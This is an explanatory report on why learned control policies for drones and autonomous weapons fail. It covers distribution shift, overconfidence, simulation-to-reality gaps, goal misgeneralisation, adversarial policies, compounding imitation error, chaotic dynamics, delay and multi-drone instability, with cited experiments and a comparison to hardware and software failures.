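Policies that steer can also take shortcuts, especially if they learn by imitation. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) cites earlier driving programs that scored competitively using the car's own motion and its route, without any view of the road. A car's recent motion is a good guide to what a human driver does next, but it fails as a guide when something steps into the road.

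### High confidence on unfamiliar inputs

A network's confidence scores often don't fall when its inputs differ from its training data. This makes distribution shift more harmful, because a drone can't rely on a drop in scores as a signal to hold its fire.

Part of the reason is that many classifiers give high confidence to inputs far from their training data. A classifier computes a raw score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. With two labels and raw scores *a* and *b*, the probability of the first label is 1/(1 + exp(−(a − b))). A gap of 2 between the scores gives 0.88, and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995. Many networks consist of simple units called ReLUs, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero, so the network computes a function made of straight pieces. Far enough from the training data, an input that moves still further away stays on one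 piece, and the gap between the scores usually keeps growing in proportion to the distance. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that these networks therefore give high confidence almost everywhere far from their data. The result applies to inputs that can move away without limit. Camera pixels have a minimum and a maximum brightness, so experiments are needed to find out whether the same happens with images.

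Mao and colleagues ran an experiment with a small model car that carried a camera around an indoor track about 20 metres long. They trained a network on ordinary laps to estimate, from a single image, the probability that the car would still be safely on the track some moments later. They then tested it in darkness, with blurred images, with disturbed steering and throttle commands, and with processing delays. The network's stated probabilities differed from the true frequencies by 27 percentage points on average, and by more than 36 in darkness. Its confidence was also little better than chance at revealing that conditions had changed. Given a random pair of images, one normal and one from the changed conditions, the network was less confident about the changed one only about 54 times in 100. A separate detector did much better, so the images contained information about the change that the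 confidence score didn't reflect.

This undermines the natural safety rule of letting the machine handle confident cases and passing doubtful ones to a person. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested the rule on models that interpret satellite images, under increasingly severe cloud, motion blur and other corruption. On clean images, setting aside the least confident 10 per cent of answers made the rest more accurate. This benefit shrank to nothing as the corruption grew worse, and for the most overconfident models, setting those answers aside made the rest less accurate. An operator who reviewed only the doubtful cases would have missed the most important errors.

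### From the simulator to the air

A policy trained in a simulator faces its first distribution shift as soon as it flies in the real world. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, describes closing the gap between simulation and reality as one of the most pressing problems in robotics, but also reports that many projects have overcome it.

Ferede and colleagues measured how much worse a policy can perform on a real drone than in the simulator where it was trained. Their track was a figure of eight with seven square gates, each 1.5 metres wide, and a small network on the drone sent commands directly to the four motors. They estimated the simulator's physical constants from flights of the actual drone and trained the policy on 100 million simulated time steps. The 3-inch drone passed 46 gates in 12 simulated seconds, but 5, 5 and 7 in three real flights. The 5-inch drone passed 59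 or 60 gates in simulation and 8, 13 and 8 in real flights.

The simulated drone differed from the real one mainly in its physics, such as how the motors and the air respond at high speed, and the policy had learned to exploit the simulated behaviour. Vision played no part in the failure, because an external camera system measured each drone's position and attitude and the policy never had to interpret an image.

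Relying on a camera can widen the gap between simulated and real performance. *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (2026) describes a policy that flies a drone through a moving opening. The policy succeeded in 99.3 per cent of 1,000 simulated runs and in 8 of 10 real ones. Ten flights are too few to estimate the real success rate precisely, but a policy with a true rate of 99.3 per cent would fail at least twice in only about one in 500 sets of ten flights. One likely reason for the difference is that the drone loses sight of the opening's edges just before it passes through, while the opening keeps moving.

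### Keeping the skill, losing the goal

In the failures above, the policy recognises less or flies worse. A policy can also keep all its ability but use it to pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. This can happen when two goals require the same behaviour in nearly every training situation, so that the reward hardly distinguishes them.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied goal misgeneralization with a simulated mouse rewarded for reaching cheese in a maze. In most training mazes, the cheese lay in the top left corner. In the rest, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10, it could be elsewhere. The researchers then tested the trained mice with the cheese away from the corner. The mice still went competently to the corner and left the cheese, unless mazes where the cheese could be elsewhere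 had made up about 10 per cent of training. A task with keys and chests had a similar threshold. In a third task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, exceptions making up 1 per cent of training were enough to prevent the failure.

The paper also proves that ordinary training allows this. Scale the rewards so that no maze is worth more than 1, and suppose that training stops once the average reward is within ε of the best possible. A policy that always runs to the corner loses nothing in the ordinary mazes and at most 1 in each telling maze. If telling mazes make up a share α of training, the policy's average loss is at most α, so training can end with this policy whenever α ≤ ε. Now suppose that telling mazes make up a share β of the mazes in use, and that ignoring the cheese loses more than *C* in each. The average loss in use is then more than β*C*. With α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.9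 and *C* = 0.8, the loss is at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.72 in use. The theorem shows that this can happen but does not estimate how often it does.

A strike drone trained in a simulator where the target nearly always stood near the middle of the search area might learn to fly to the middle and dive. In the field it would still avoid trees, correct for wind and arrive on time, but it would hit whatever stood there, which would probably be more harmful than a crash. The experiments so far use simple grids, so they cannot show how likely a real drone is to learn such a goal. Predicting which goal a system will learn is also still a research problem. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents to seek particular objects, offers them two at once in a new setting and tests whether their training history predicts which one they choose.

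### An enemy who chooses the conditions

If a policy fails in one situation in 1,000, weather and terrain will produce that situation about once in 1,000 flights. An opponent who has found it can try to produce it every time, and then the average failure rate is a poor guide to how often the policy will fail. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* quotes a report by Arthur Holland Michel for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which describes conflict environments as "harsh, dynamic and adversarial" and always more varied than the data behind a system.

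Armies have long used such methods against human observers, and together they produce every kind of shift described above. Camouflage changes the image. A decoy looks like a vehicle but is not one, and a hundred decoys also change how common each kind of object is. Jamming makes a drone more dependent on its camera and on the software that interprets the images. According to Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn't*, fake rocket launchers and radars have routinely led Russian drone operators and artillery officers to waste ammunition, but machine vision has proved even easier to deceive.

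Another UNIDIR report, Puscas's *AI and International Security*, lists brittleness as a safety risk, meaning an unintended one, and puts deliberate attacks under cybersecurity. This division suits weapons less well than office software, because a drone may respond to white winter paint on a tank, an ordinary military precaution, in the same way as to snowfall or a planned deception.

Research on games shows that a learned policy can play well on average and still have weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave and colleagues, 2020) used simulated robots that had learned to compete by playing against each other. The researchers froze one player and trained a new opponent solely to beat it. In one game, the opponent won by falling over and moving oddly on the ground, and it could win without touching its rival. The frozen player did better when the researchers hid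 the opponent's position from it, so observing the opponent had caused it to fail. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023), a trained opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. It won by drawing KataGo into blunders rather than by playing Go well, and human experts could learn to do the same. An army has far fewer chances to practise against the enemy's drones than a program has to practise Go, although captured drones reduce that difference.

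### The Lancet footage

The Lancet-3 is the best-known case of a fielded drone that appeared to fail in this way, but it is weak evidence because nobody has published why the drone in the January 2024 footage locked onto an armoured vehicle and then struck debris.

A shift in the inputs could explain the swerve. In the last second of a dive, the target fills more and more of the picture, and a camouflaged vehicle may resemble the rubble around it. The footage can't confirm this. Breaking Defense points out that the box around a target in such videos may mean that the software is guiding the drone, or only that it is marking the target for an operator who is still flying. If an operator was steering, the software may not have caused the swerve.

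In mid-February 2024 the journalist David Hambling noticed that the boxes and the words "target locked" had disappeared from about two weeks of new Lancet videos, and concluded that Russia had withdrawn the software because it was not ready. Three specialists told Breaking Defense that this was plausible or probable. One of them, Alexander Kott, formerly chief scientist at the US Army Research Laboratory, doubted that independent confirmation could exist, since it would require Russian documents or the drone's code. Footage cited by the Institute for the Study of War suggests that Lancets could hit some artillery and rocket launchers but does not show them pursuing camouflaged targets. This could reflect a weakness in recognition or a choice by operators not to pursue such targets.

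Russia has not given up on the idea. TSN's *How AI-guided Lancet drone reached central Kyiv* reports that the wreckage of a Lancet, said to have AI on board, fell in central Kyiv. In the article, retired major Oleksii Hetman explains that such drones compare their camera images with a stored photograph or short video of the target.

### What better training can and cannot fix

Developers can make the simulator less predictable. In *domain randomisation*, they vary its settings at random so that the policy has to cope with a whole range of them. Ferede and colleagues multiplied nearly every physical constant by a random factor, for example between 0.9 and 1.1 for a variation of 10 per cent. For one further policy they drew the constants from ranges wide enough to include both drones. The 3-inch drone passed this many gates in 12 seconds:

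| Variation in training | Simulator | Three real flights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 5, 5, 7 |
| 10% | 46 | 39, 39, 38 |
| 20% | 43 | 36, 35, 35 |
| 30% | 41 | 37, 37, 37 |
| Ranges covering both drones | 42 | 31, 31, 31 |

A variation of 10 per cent closed most of the gap. More variation made the policies more tolerant but slower, and a military customer might reasonably prefer either tolerance or speed. The method sometimes also helps with conditions the developers did not vary. The drone in *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026) flew through openings that moved unpredictably, although it had trained only on fixed ones. But developers cannot depend on this. Even with 30 per cent variation, Ferede's policies for one drone crashed almost every time on the other, whose constants lay outside the range. Developers have to choose the ranges, so the method mainly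 protects against changes they have thought of.

Random variation also does little to prepare a policy for situations that are possible in the simulator but rare, as the mouse showed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried using a second program to find mazes where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible score, then training the policy on those. If the mouse ignores the cheese, mazes with the cheese in odd places soon become common in training. In the corner task, every version of this method taught the mouse the right goal when only 1 per cent of the original mazes could distinguish the right goal from the wrong one. But the program has to estimate the best possible score, and in the task with keys and chests, poor estimates made one version perform worse than plain random variation.

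Data from the field avoid the simulator's approximations, but according to *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), more data reduce shortcuts only if they add the variation that matters. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a robot arm and two cameras. In the training data, each camera was always paired with a different instruction. When the researchers swapped the pairings, the arm often ignored the instruction and did the task that had gone with the camera, and it succeeded only 20 per cent of the time. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed by both cameras, success rose to 75 per cent and the arm no longer confused the tasks. In a simulated version, they increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. Success fell to zero because the viewpoint had become an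 even better clue to the task.

Collecting training images unevenly can also do harm. Shaya trained networks with images from the test angle for most vehicle types but not for a few. At a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy on those few was 9.0 per cent, compared with 22.4 per cent when no type had images from that angle. The networks misclassified most images of those few as types that had training images from the test angle. If the same holds for snow, an army that photographs enemy armour in winter but not ambulances could make its detector more likely to mistake an ambulance for armour than if it had collected no winter images.

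Collecting data evenly also takes organisation. In 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that Russia still needed a shared system for storing and analysing front-line data before it could train its drones systematically. Ukraine already had one, Delta, which combines information from drones, satellites, fixed cameras and reconnaissance units.

With a steady supply of data, developers can retrain often to keep up with the seasons and the enemy's habits. But each update is based on recent data, and the enemy can change its behaviour again after the update is deployed. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that a model repeatedly adjusted for one theatre may become too specialised and do worse elsewhere, even in surroundings included in its original training. Each update is also a new network, so earlier test results may no longer hold. Retraining may also fail to remove a weakness that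 an opponent has found. Wang, Gleave and colleagues could still beat versions of KataGo that had trained specifically against their attack.

Retraining helps least when the correct label for an image has changed. New pictures of the pickup trucks look just like the old ones, so until a person notices that the trucks now carry refugees and relabels the pictures, each round of training will reinforce the old answer.

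## How small errors grow in the control loop

Snow, fresh paint and a chipped propeller can change a drone's inputs, but so can the learned policy itself, because every turn it commands affects where the drone goes and what its camera sees next. Steering formulas A and B both fitted the same pilot's recordings but gave different commands more than 3 metres from the path. Even without a strong gust, a few slightly weak corrections may let a drone using B drift past 3 metres, where B's corrections fall further and further short of what the pilot would have done.

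Researchers call this growth of small errors *compounding error*. According to the textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), it can start with gaps in the demonstrations, noisy sensors or commands that take effect late. A policy can therefore have a low error on recorded flights and still fail once it is in control, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) also notes.

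### Why the cost can grow with the square of the flight time

Suppose a model trained to imitate a pilot makes *T* decisions during a flight. It picks a different action from the pilot with probability ε in the situations that the pilot got into. If mistakes did not affect later decisions, the expected number of bad steps per flight would be *T*ε.

But a mistake may take the drone somewhere the pilot never went, where the recordings are no guide. In the worst case the drone never finds its way back and every remaining step is bad. The chance that the first mistake comes at step *t* is at most ε, and that mistake spoils *T* − *t* + 1 steps, including its own. Adding this up over the whole flight gives

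ε · [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = ε · T(T + 1)/2

With ten decisions a second and ε = 0.001, the expected number of bad steps in a 10-second flight is up to about 5, compared with 0.1 if mistakes had no after-effects. For a 20-second flight, it is up to about 20. Doubling the length of the flight roughly quadruples this upper limit.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the result in much the same way. The original theorem, by the roboticists Ross and Bagnell, limits the extra cost to *T*²ε. This limit is about twice as high because ε is an average over the flight, and the mistakes might all come near the start. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the theorem and point out that the cost does grow this fast on some problems. On many tasks it grows more slowly, since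 a drone that has drifted a metre sideways can often still see where it should be.

### Corrections in the places the learner reaches

More recordings of good flying do little to solve the problem, because a good pilot seldom gets into trouble. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is *DAgger* (Dataset Aggregation). Developers train a policy on an expert's demonstrations, let it act and record the situations it gets into. The expert then gives the right action for each situation. The developers add these answers to the training data, train a new policy on all of it and repeat.

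To see why this helps, let ε now be the policy's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and let *u* be the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the flight if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Suppose the expert flies the whole of the first flight, and the policy flies one more of the opening steps on each later flight. Each added step raises the expected cost by at most *u*ε, so when the policy flies all *T* steps, the expected extra cost is at most *uT*ε. If the error rate is still 0.001 and the expert can recover from any mistake with at most 3 bad steps, the expected extra cost is at most 0.3 for the 10-second flight and 0.6 for the 20-second flight.

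That limit grows linearly with *T* only if the expert can recover from mistakes. If a wrong turn puts the drone into a wall, the expert cannot recover, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the limit can again grow with the square of *T*. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth, even if it can ask the expert for help along the way.

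Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a floating track with no barriers. A linear policy chose the steering five times a second from a shrunken image of the screen. When they trained it only on a human player's laps, the kart kept falling off, and more laps didn't help because they were nearly all alike. With DAgger, which added one lap of about 1,000 data points in each round, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. In Super Mario Bros., a policy trained only on expert play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert had always jumped well before reaching them, so the policy had no examples of getting free.

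The method is expensive for a strike drone because developers have to let partly trained policies fly into danger. They can do this in a simulator, but then the corrections cover only the situations the policy reaches there.

### Newer results on long flights

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain imitation can sometimes achieve linear growth without any corrections. Their method trains the policy to give the highest possible probability to the expert's recorded actions. The probability of a whole flight is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so this training limits the chance δ that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in the flight. Even if a departure ruins the whole flight, the expected loss of performance is at most *T*δ. The result requires that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that the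 policy applies one rule throughout the flight, and that the network can represent the expert's rule. A human pilot is unlikely to meet the first condition exactly. For experts who vary, the paper proves that the loss can again grow with the square of *T*.

A steering policy that chooses between "left" and "right" can match the expert pilot exactly, but one that chooses an angle will give, say, 4.01 degrees where the pilot gave 4. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that these small errors can grow exponentially. In their worst case, the error in use after T steps is at least proportional to 1.05<sup>T</sup> times the error on the demonstrations, until it reaches a ceiling. That factor is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. The result holds even when the vehicle settles by itself after a disturbance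 and the expert flies smoothly.

The proof involves two possible vehicles and an expert for each. Each expert keeps its own vehicle steady but would destabilise the other, and the learner can't tell from the demonstrations which vehicle it has. As a simplified example, suppose a pilot corrects by 1.5 times the error on a sluggish drone, which moves only two thirds as far as commanded. Each correction then cancels the error exactly. On a livelier drone that moves one and a half times as far as commanded, the same rule turns an error of 10 metres into 12.5 metres on the other side, then 15.6 metres back on the first side. The learner could avoid this by doing nothing, but then it would not be imitating the pilot.

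Simchowitz and colleagues show that if a vehicle may be unstable without control, no algorithm that learns only from expert demonstrations can rule out exponential growth in errors. A quadcopter tips over without control, so a policy that learned from such demonstrations to command its motors directly would face this harder case. The problem is easier if the policy only proposes a position or speed for a classical flight controller to hold. The classical controller's tuning also matters, because in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) the strength of its corrections affects how far the imitator's errors grow.

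*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two ways to prevent errors from growing exponentially. In the first, the policy commits to a short sequence of actions, or "chunk", before reading the sensors again. This stops it from reacting to its own errors at every step, but works only if the vehicle remains stable while the chunk runs. On a simulated running robot that lacks this stability, the results were "disastrous". The second method disturbs the expert's commands during some demonstrations, so that the expert has to recover. The recording must contain the command the expert intended, not the disturbed one, or the policy learns the disturbance too. In simulated running tasks, this method performed about as well as DAgger and needed only one round of data collection.

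The exponential result describes the worst case, and experiments have found milder effects. Foster and colleagues trained models to imitate a simulated two-legged walker, whose actions are continuous, and found that the relative shortfall in reward did not grow with the length of the walk. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, tested for compounding error in a simulated robot arm attaching a leg to a table. Compounding error clearly affected the results with 100 demonstrations, but its influence was modest with 200 to 1,000. The arm still failed often in some versions of the task, mainly because it kept switching between courses of action. Compounding error is therefore most worrying where demonstrations are few or cover too narrow a range of situations.

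### Measuring sensitivity with the Lyapunov exponent

Compounding error is a gap between a policy and its expert. A policy's behaviour may also depend heavily on tiny differences in its starting point, and this can happen without any expert to compare it with. The *Lyapunov exponent*, λ, measures how quickly two nearly identical starting states move apart on average. If δ<sub>0</sub> is the initial difference and δ<sub>t</sub> the difference after *t* steps, then

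λ = lim (1/t) · ln( |δ<sub>t</sub>| / |δ<sub>0</sub>| )

where the limit is for a very small initial difference and a very long time. Roughly, |δ<sub>t</sub>| = |δ<sub>0</sub>| · e<sup>λt</sup>. With a negative exponent the two paths converge, so the system forgets a small disturbance. With a positive one they separate exponentially. A system has several exponents, one for each independent direction in which its state can vary, and the largest usually decides how fast a small error grows. If the largest is positive but their sum is negative, nearby paths separate while staying within a limited region. This is *chaos*, and it makes detailed long-range prediction impossible even when nothing in the system is random.

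If the exponent is 0.1 per step and the drone's sensors are off by 0.0001 in some unit, the error reaches 1 when 0.0001 · e<sup>0.1t</sup> = 1, which gives *t* = ln(10,000)/0.1, or about 92 steps. Sensors ten times more accurate add only ln(10)/0.1, or about 23 steps. At 20 steps a second, the original sensors allow about 4.6 seconds of useful prediction, and the better ones add just over a second.

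*On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses 1/λ, the "Lyapunov time", as the horizon beyond which predictions become effectively meaningless. If λ is 0.1 per step, that horizon is only 10 steps, and an error grows just 2.7-fold in that time. Forecasts based on a good sensor stay useful several times longer, so the Lyapunov time is better understood as a unit for measuring the horizon.

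### Chaos in simulated walkers

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured these exponents for policies trained with three reinforcement learning algorithms, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), TD3 and Dreamer V3, on seven simulated tasks. Three tasks were simple: moving a point to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging the pole up before balancing it. In the other four, a two-legged walker had to stand, walk or run, or a "cheetah" had to run. Young and Pugeault trained three policies for each combination of algorithm and task. From each of 20 starting states, they followed differences of 0.0001 over 1,000 steps, rescaling them every 10 steps to keep them small. The simulator and the policies had no randomness, so any separation came from the dynamics alone.

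With no controller, the largest exponent was zero in every task. On the simple tasks, SAC and TD3 gave negative exponents, so disturbances died out, while Dreamer V3 gave slightly positive ones. On the four standing, walking and running tasks, all three algorithms produced chaotic motion. In one demonstration, the researchers changed the starting angle of the walker's torso by 0.0005 degrees in either direction. The runs had clearly separated after about 50 steps and ended with substantially different total rewards. Young and Pugeault argue that an attacker could exploit this sensitivity by repeatedly nudging a system towards its worst outcomes.

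Their remedy, *Lyapunov regularisation*, adds a penalty to the training of Dreamer V3, which already contains a learned model that predicts what will happen next. The researchers had this model predict three possible futures from the same state, measured how far the predictions diverged, and penalised the policy when they diverged widely. The table shows the largest exponent and the average reward, out of a possible 1,000.

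| Task | Exponent before | Exponent after | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point to target | 0.0326 | −0.0275 | 869.5 | 880.5 |
| Balance pole | 0.0249 | 0.0231 | 978.6 | 970.5 |
| Swing pole up | 0.0149 | 0.0235 | 781.4 | 866.4 |
| Walker stands | 0.1688 | 0.0654 | 973.0 | 961.6 |
| Walker walks | 0.1614 | 0.1405 | 948.6 | 950.7 |
| Walker runs | 0.1345 | 0.1106 | 646.3 | 698.4 |
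| Cheetah runs | 0.0337 | 0.0283 | 737.7 | 675.2 |

The penalty lowered the exponent in six tasks and raised it in one, but only the point task became stable. With the penalty, an error of 0.0001 would take about 141 steps to reach 1 for the standing walker, up from 55, but only 66 for the walking one, up from 57. When the researchers added random noise to the observations in six of the tasks, the penalised policies earned more reward than ordinary Dreamer V3 in four and about the same in the other two.

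A later paper by the same researchers, *GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026), had more success. It traces some of the chaos to rewards that leave part of the movement unconstrained. The reward for a walking humanoid depends only on the height, angle and speed of its torso, so it does not directly encourage the policy to keep the limbs on a repeatable path. GIFT takes a trained policy, selects its best run out of 128 and trains the policy further to follow that run in every observed dimension. For SAC policies, the exponents fell by factors of 8 to 56. In the humanoid walking task, the exponent dropped from 0.1918 to 0.0034, and the reward rose slightly because the original humanoid sometimes fell over. For policies trained with PPO, another algorithm, the exponents fell by at most a factor of about three and one rose, so the paper's figures do not support its claim of a tenfold improvement for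 both algorithms.

The PPO results also show that a low exponent does not guarantee a good policy. Before the extra training, PPO had an exponent of 0.0117 on humanoid walking, but its reward was 27.6 out of 1,000, so it had hardly learned the task. In the 2024 results, the ordinary standing walker had the highest exponent in the table but scored 973. Its exact posture was unpredictable, but it stayed upright. For a weapon, it matters which quantity is unpredictable. Small variations in how a drone wobbles on its way to a target may be harmless, but similar variations in where it strikes would not be.

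Neither paper tested an aircraft. A walker's feet repeatedly hit the ground, and a slightly earlier or later contact can change the next step a great deal, whereas a drone in open air has no such contacts. The experiments also do not show that learning causes the chaos. They compared learned controllers with no controller at all, and an uncontrolled walker presumably collapses and lies still, which is easy to predict. A fairer comparison would use a classical controller that also makes the walker walk. Classical controllers can become unstable too, for example when a handwritten rule makes a drone correct by two and a half times the error.

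### Acting on old information

Delay can make even a cautious rule unstable. A drone that corrects by half the error in each cycle normally settles. But if it starts 10 metres to the right of its path and each correction uses a measurement three cycles old, it keeps turning left after it has reached the path, because it is still responding to errors it has already corrected. It swings 12.5 metres to the left of the path, then 15 metres to the right, and the swings keep growing. Correcting by a fifth of the error makes the loop settle again, but the drone then responds more slowly to a gust.

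A drone with a camera and a neural network has several sources of delay, including image exposure, the network's computing time and the motors' response. Simulators can hide part of this delay because, as Zeng and colleagues note, the world in many simulated experiments pauses while the policy computes its next action. A real drone keeps moving during that time, so for a policy trained without delay, this is one more difference between simulation and reality.

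Chunking, by design, makes a policy act on older information. Zeng and colleagues report that some leading robot policies act for half a second to a second before using new observations. A drone flying at 20 metres per second would cover 10 to 20 metres in that time. The delay may be acceptable for a robot arm folding cloth, but it would be risky for a drone flying among trees.

### Rapid switching

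Learned controllers often switch their commands back and forth many times a second. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) reports this even in a toy problem with no noise or complicated physics, where the ideal action was to move by the remaining distance to the goal. The trained policies acted almost like an on-off switch, making large moves in one direction or the other. On real quadcopters, an earlier learned controller had switched its motor commands so rapidly that the motors could overheat or the drone could become unflyable.

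Their remedy subtracts two penalties from *J*, the ordinary training objective:

J − a · ‖π(s<sub>t</sub>) − π(s<sub>t+1</sub>)‖ − b · ‖π(s<sub>t</sub>) − π(s′)‖

Here π(s) is the action that the policy takes in state *s*, *s′* is a slightly altered copy of the current state, and *a* and *b* set the strength of the penalties. One penalty discourages abrupt changes in action from one moment to the next, and the other discourages different actions in similar states. On a real drone, the new controller used almost 80 per cent less power than the earlier learned one. The researchers also tried filtering the commands of trained networks, a standard remedy in classical control, and got inconsistent results.

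The problem has persisted. *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Quadrotor Low-Level Control* (2025) warns of overheating and mechanical failure when policies move from the simulator to real drones, and *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) calls rapid oscillation a significant obstacle to practical use. But learned controllers can avoid it. In real flights described in *How to Train your Quadrotor* (2020), a learned controller was smoother than a classical one and followed the pilot's commands more closely.

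### Two good choices and one bad result

A policy can also oscillate between plans. For example, a drone heading straight for a tree with equal room on both sides may start to go left, then turn right because the next image makes right look slightly better. If it keeps switching, it may hit the tree even though either plan would have worked. Training can cause a related error. If the pilot passed trees on the left in half the training recordings and on the right in the other half, a policy that minimises its average squared error will steer straight ahead, which is the average of the two.

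Zeng and colleagues recorded this kind of switching in simulated robot arms. One arm had to push a T-shaped block into position, but it jittered between pushing the block to the right and moving around to push it upwards until time ran out. Another was reaching for a light switch when it abruptly changed course towards a stove knob and collided with its surroundings. A third repeatedly lined up a table leg but never inserted it.

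The researchers attribute most of these failures to a lack of memory. The human demonstrators knew what they had just been trying to do, but the policy received only the last two images. An image taken halfway between two options may not show which one the robot had chosen. Three rounds of DAgger-style corrections fixed clumsy movements but did not remove the endless repetition. Committing to longer chunks of actions helped but slowed reactions. Longer memory worked better when there was enough data. With 1,000 simulated demonstrations, policies that reacted quickly and had a memory of 12 to 20 images succeeded up to 93.2 per cent of the time, compared with 90.6 per cent for the best policy with two images.

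A weapon that picks its own target can switch back and forth between two objects with nearly equal scores. To prevent this, engineers can require a new target to outscore the current one by a clear margin before the weapon switches. A large margin stops the switching, but it also keeps the weapon on a wrong target for longer after better images arrive. Unstable labels can do harm even when the plan does not change. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a test car's software kept reclassifying a pedestrian before the car struck and killed her.

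### Machines that react to one another

When several drones fly together, each one's actions become part of the others' inputs. Suppose two drones are 8 metres apart when they should be 10, and each corrects by 1.2 times the error in the gap. If only one drone reacts, the error shrinks from 2 metres to 0.4 and then to 0.08, alternating between too close and too far. If both react at once, their combined correction is 2.4 times the error, which grows from 2 metres to 2.8, then 3.9, then 5.5. Testing either drone beside a partner that flew straight ahead would not reveal this problem.

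Errors can also grow along a line of drones. If each drone follows the one ahead and exaggerates its sideways movements by 20 per cent, a 1-metre wobble by the leader becomes a 6.2-metre swing by the tenth follower. The last drones may hit something even though no single drone diverges.

Neither example depends on machine learning. Machines can also reinforce one another's errors through the information they share, as the Patriot units near Karbala did, according to the US account of that shootdown. Machine learning adds another difficulty, because a policy is trained with only certain partners. These may be copies of itself, an older version or simple scripted drones, and an enemy's drones are unlikely to behave like any of them.

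A software update to one drone can also make a pair unstable. If two drones each correct the gap between them by 0.9 times the error, the total correction is 1.8 times the error and the gap settles. If an update makes one of them correct by 1.2 times the error, the total rises to 2.1 and the gap swings more and more widely. This happens even though the updated drone still flies well alone and the other drone's software has not changed.

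## How these failures differ from conventional ones

Learned components often fail without any part being broken, so methods that count broken parts suit these failures badly. For example, if two drones swung apart after a software update, a mechanic who inspected them would find nothing wrong with either. The table compares failures of learned components with those of hardware and of programmed software, meaning code whose rules an engineer wrote.

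| | Hardware | Programmed software | Learned component |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a failure? | Age, load, heat or a manufacturing defect | An input or internal state that the code handles wrongly | Conditions unlike those in training, or a misleading cue |
| Is a part broken? | Usually | No, but some lines of code are wrong | No, and often no single number in the network is wrong |
| Is the failure visible? | Often, at least on inspection | Sometimes, as an error message or a halt | Seldom, because the output looks normal |
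| Do failures cluster in a fleet? | Sometimes, through a bad batch or shared storage | Yes, in every copy that meets the trigger | Yes, in most copies that meet the same conditions |
| Is a fix local? | Yes | Usually | Seldom, because retraining changes the whole network |
| Does past performance predict the future? | Well, at the same age and under the same conditions | Well, for inputs like those already tried | Only while the surroundings and the enemy's behaviour stay similar |

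These are typical cases, and a real failure may involve more than one column. For example, a scratched lens can blur the images a network receives, and a hand-coded threshold can then trigger an attack based on a doubtful score.

### Triggers, broken parts and visibility

Hardware failures usually leave evidence. On 31 August 2025 the US military lost an MQ-9A Reaper, a remotely piloted aircraft. Air Force investigators found that a wire inside the fuel control unit had chafed, which starved the engine of fuel. Mechanics can look for the same damage in every other Reaper.

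A failure in programmed software can come from faulty lines of code, and once someone has found them, other engineers can check the reasoning, as they did with the Patriot's clock. A learned component may contain no such faulty part, because every number in the network is the one that training produced, and together the numbers give good answers on most inputs. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) points out that an autonomous weapon that has failed may go on functioning, "but in a very altered way".

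Armies publish little about how their AI fails, so Cummings (2026) examined self-driving cars in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*. She describes four groups of crashes from 2023. In half of the crashes, another vehicle hit the self-driving car from behind, possibly because the car had braked for an obstacle that didn't exist. In a third, the car responded badly to another road user's unexpected behaviour. Missed obstacles accounted for 10 per cent and bad plans for 7 per cent. According to Cummings, designers had anticipated only these last two groups, so about five crashes in six were of kinds that emerged on real roads.

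The figure for imaginary obstacles is probably too high. Nobody has established what causes the false detections, and a rear-end collision doesn't prove that one occurred. Only about 30 per cent of human drivers' crashes are rear-end collisions, but a car that avoids other kinds of crash will have a larger share of these even if it never brakes without reason. The list of surprises is more relevant to weapons. If designers failed to foresee most of the crashes on public streets, they will probably miss more failures on a battlefield, where they can gather less data.

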